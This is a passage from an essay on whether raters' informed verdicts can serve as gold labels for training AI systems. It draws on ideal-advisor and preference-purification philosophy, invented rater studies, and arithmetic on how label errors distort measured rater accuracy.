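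Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks she shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

A similar problem could affect raters. Suppose a ten-session course on manipulative language makes a rater dislike any praise. The rater's new verdict on the warm answer may be well informed but a poor guide to what they wanted before the course, or to what users who never took it want.

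The best reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. She describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. A rater who reads two short answers and learns one date is close to these conditions, and the date is unlikely to change their personality. However, the user in the example is panicking, so a calm rater's verdict may differ from the user's. The rater may see more clearly what would help, or may have forgotten what panic is like.

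In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu offers another reply to Rosati, who worries that full-information accounts tie people to their current motives even when those motives conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu treats those ideals as part of a person's motives. On this view, a rater who wishes they didn't enjoy flattery already has a reason to reject the flattering answer before the researcher tells them anything.

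The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses a proposal for AI systems to work out what people would want if they knew more. One commenter suggests distinguishing between informing people and changing them by asking how a person's present values judge a new experience, rather than adopting whatever desires the experience would produce. Heroin addicts may think heroin is a great idea, but the commenter observes that heroin's ability to create this desire is no reason to give it to anyone.

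Pairs in which both answers are correct but one is warmer help separate experts' errors from their tastes, and they can also be used to detect this kind of change. A note about the date of the Constitution should not affect which answer raters choose in these pairs. If it does, the note has probably changed the raters' standards as well as their beliefs.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

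A deeper objection is that correcting someone's errors may not reveal a preference, because they may not have one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. They argue that this approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no good reason to think such an agent exists.

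One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others were given the mug first and then named a price for selling it back, and their median was $7.12. Being told that you already own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

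To show that better reasoning might not stop a choice from depending on how the options are displayed, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he makes no error by following Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front.

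Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, customers who choose the more expensive tariff have presumably made a mistake, because the ranking by price doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions. The date of the Constitution doesn't depend on perceptions either, but there may be no such independent standard for whether a nervous speaker needs comfort more than accuracy, as with the choice between the cake and the fruit.

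Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purified preferences without assuming an inner agent, by relying on structural rather than procedural rationality. Philosophers usually use "structural" for whether a person's attitudes fit together, and "procedural" for whether they reasoned well. A purified preference could then be the one that best fits a person's other attitudes, whether or not an inner agent has worked it out. This seems right for a rater who nearly always wants to hear about errors and approved the warm answer only because they missed one. The definition helps less when two preferences fit equally well.

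Savage's correction of his choices in Allais's problem illustrates the difficulty. To decide which of his two conflicting choices to change, he asked himself whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for 10-to-1 odds of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed the choice that disagreed with that answer. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. If Savage had felt surest about a different question, he might have changed the other choice.

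A commenter on Gwern's outline suggests accepting this limit. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better for that person. A developer can similarly record a tie, or no verdict, when informed judgments conflict.

The order and framing of information can distort a rater's verdict even when every statement is true. Infante and colleagues cite research in which people judging their satisfaction with life give extra weight to whatever aspect has their attention. A note about a date draws attention to dates, so it may make accuracy seem more important to the rater than it otherwise would. The best solution is the one Sobel's ice-cream tester uses, which is to vary the order and see which preference stays the same. If none does, the average over the orders doesn't represent a preference.

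### Two helpers and two informed verdicts

Suppose a user's friend has pulled out of a shared holiday, and the user asks a chatbot whether to demand half of the lost deposit. One answer advises asking for the money and the other advises letting it go. Two AI helpers write notes for the raters, both entirely true. One note points out that the friend had promised in writing to split any losses and that the user is short of money. The other points out that the friend cancelled because her father fell ill and that she had paid for their previous trip.

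In this invented study, two random groups of 100 raters judge the answers three times. The table shows how many choose the answer that advises asking for the money.

| | Group that reads about the promise first | Group that reads about the illness first |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 52 | 52 |
| One note | 76 | 30 |
| Both notes | 41 | 61 |

A researcher who used only the helper that mentions the promise would report that informed raters favour asking for the money by 76 to 24. With the other helper, the result would be 70 to 30 against asking. The same people can also give opposite informed verdicts, since at least 35 raters in the first group favoured asking after one note and letting it go after two.

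Both groups end up with the same facts, yet their majorities disagree. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the note raters read last probably had more influence.

The researcher could bring everyone back a week later and list all four facts on one page in random order. If both groups then split about evenly, the effect of the original order has worn off. Half the raters may consistently favour asking and half letting it go, which would mean they have settled preferences and disagree. Or most raters may switch from one occasion to the next, as Infante and colleagues would expect of people with no settled preference. Both cases produce the same totals, so the researcher has to track each rater's verdicts across occasions.

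Occasional switching can still be noise. If a rater has a settled preference and expresses it correctly 90% of the time, four separate judgments will all match it only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The usual control group would show how much switching to expect.

### Tests for an informed verdict

Before treating informed verdicts as gold labels, researchers should see whether they survive several changes.

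| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| A different helper assists with the same answers | The verdict depends on which points the helper chose to raise |
| The same information comes in a different order | Raters give extra weight to what they read first or last |
| The rater judges again after a delay | The verdict reflected a mood, or a wish to please the researcher |
| Several informed raters judge separately | They have different standards, or some still lack a relevant fact |
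| Raters judge items with known answers | The information does not make them accurate |

A study can also appear to pass because it is too small. With 100 raters for each helper, the margin of error on the difference between helpers is about 14 points, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the helper doesn't matter. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 raters per helper. A better test is to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then check whether the results rule out anything larger.

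Most of these tests measure consistency, and raters who rely too heavily on similar helpers can be consistently wrong. Only the items with known answers can be used to check raters against something outside the study. These items should look like the others, because raters who recognise a test may take more care. They also test only factual accuracy, so a rater who scores perfectly on them may still have no settled view about kindness.

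### When the gold label is wrong

Known answers can be wrong. Tests may pass a faulty program that breaks only on unusual inputs, or reject a correct program because it prints an extra space. Even a small share of such errors can make good raters look gullible.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and 5% of the gold labels are wrong at random. Then 40 correct answers are labeled wrong and 10 wrong answers are labeled correct, so 230 answers are labeled wrong in total. A perfect rater will approve 40 of these, so the rater's false positive rate will appear to be 17% when it is really zero. If the model improves until only 50 answers are wrong, about half of the answers labeled wrong will really be correct, and the perfect rater's apparent false positive rate will rise to about 50%.

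The natural remedy, having an expert recheck every item on which the informed raters and the label disagree, misses the items on which both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, and the expert sides with the raters on 60 and with the label on 40. The raters' accuracy appears to rise from 90% to 96%. Now suppose the expert also rechecks a random sample of the 900 agreements and finds a shared error in 5% of them, which implies about 45 shared errors overall. The raters were then right on about 855 + 60 = 915 items, or 91.5%. The labels used to score them were right on about 855 + 40 = 895, or 89.5%, which makes the labels slightly less accurate than the raters.

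Shared errors are especially likely if the people who wrote the gold labels used the same helper as the raters. If a false objection convinced both groups, the raters' mistaken verdict would be counted as correct. The labellers should therefore work without the helper under test, preferably from the original source.

### When nobody can check the answer

For some tasks no gold label is available. A research plan may take years to test, and a program may be too long for anyone to read in full. Sandwiching studies can show that a helper improves non-experts' judgments where experts can check the result, but we have to assume that the improvement carries over to tasks no one can check, which are probably harder.

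Researchers can partly test the assumption by sorting the checkable items by difficulty. If assisted raters are right on 95% of easy items, 85% of moderate ones and 70% of hard ones, researchers should not expect 85% accuracy on items too hard for the experts. They can also plant errors in long answers, as OpenAI did with code, but this tests raters only on the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. Checking randomly chosen parts of an answer can expose local mistakes but may miss a flaw in how the parts fit together.

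Agreement among raters cannot establish that a verdict is correct, since they may all miss the same error. An assisted verdict on such a task may still be the best guide available. A developer who trains on it should treat it as an opinion and should not use it to measure how often other raters are wrong.

### What informed verdicts can settle

How much weight an informed verdict can bear depends on what the rater is judging.

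| Kind of judgment | How to use the informed verdict |
|---|---|
| Facts that a source can settle | As a gold label, if raters do well on known items and an expert rechecks a sample of the labels |
| Code | To supplement tests, with test results deciding behaviour that the tests cover well |
| Personal advice | As a gold label for checkable facts only; for the recommendation, as evidence of a preference if it survives different helpers, orders and delays |
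| Taste, such as tone or humour | As a correction when the rater misread the answer or missed something in it; otherwise it has no special authority over the naive verdict |
| Claims that nobody can check | As an opinion, stored with a note of which helper the rater used |

Different rows of this table can apply to different parts of the same answer. For the two answers about the Constitution, a developer could store one label for whether the date is right and another for which answer the rater prefers, along with what the rater knew at the time. The date label would stay the same even if every informed rater preferred the warm answer. The preference label would still be useful, since it might lead the developer to write a warm answer that gives the date as 1787.
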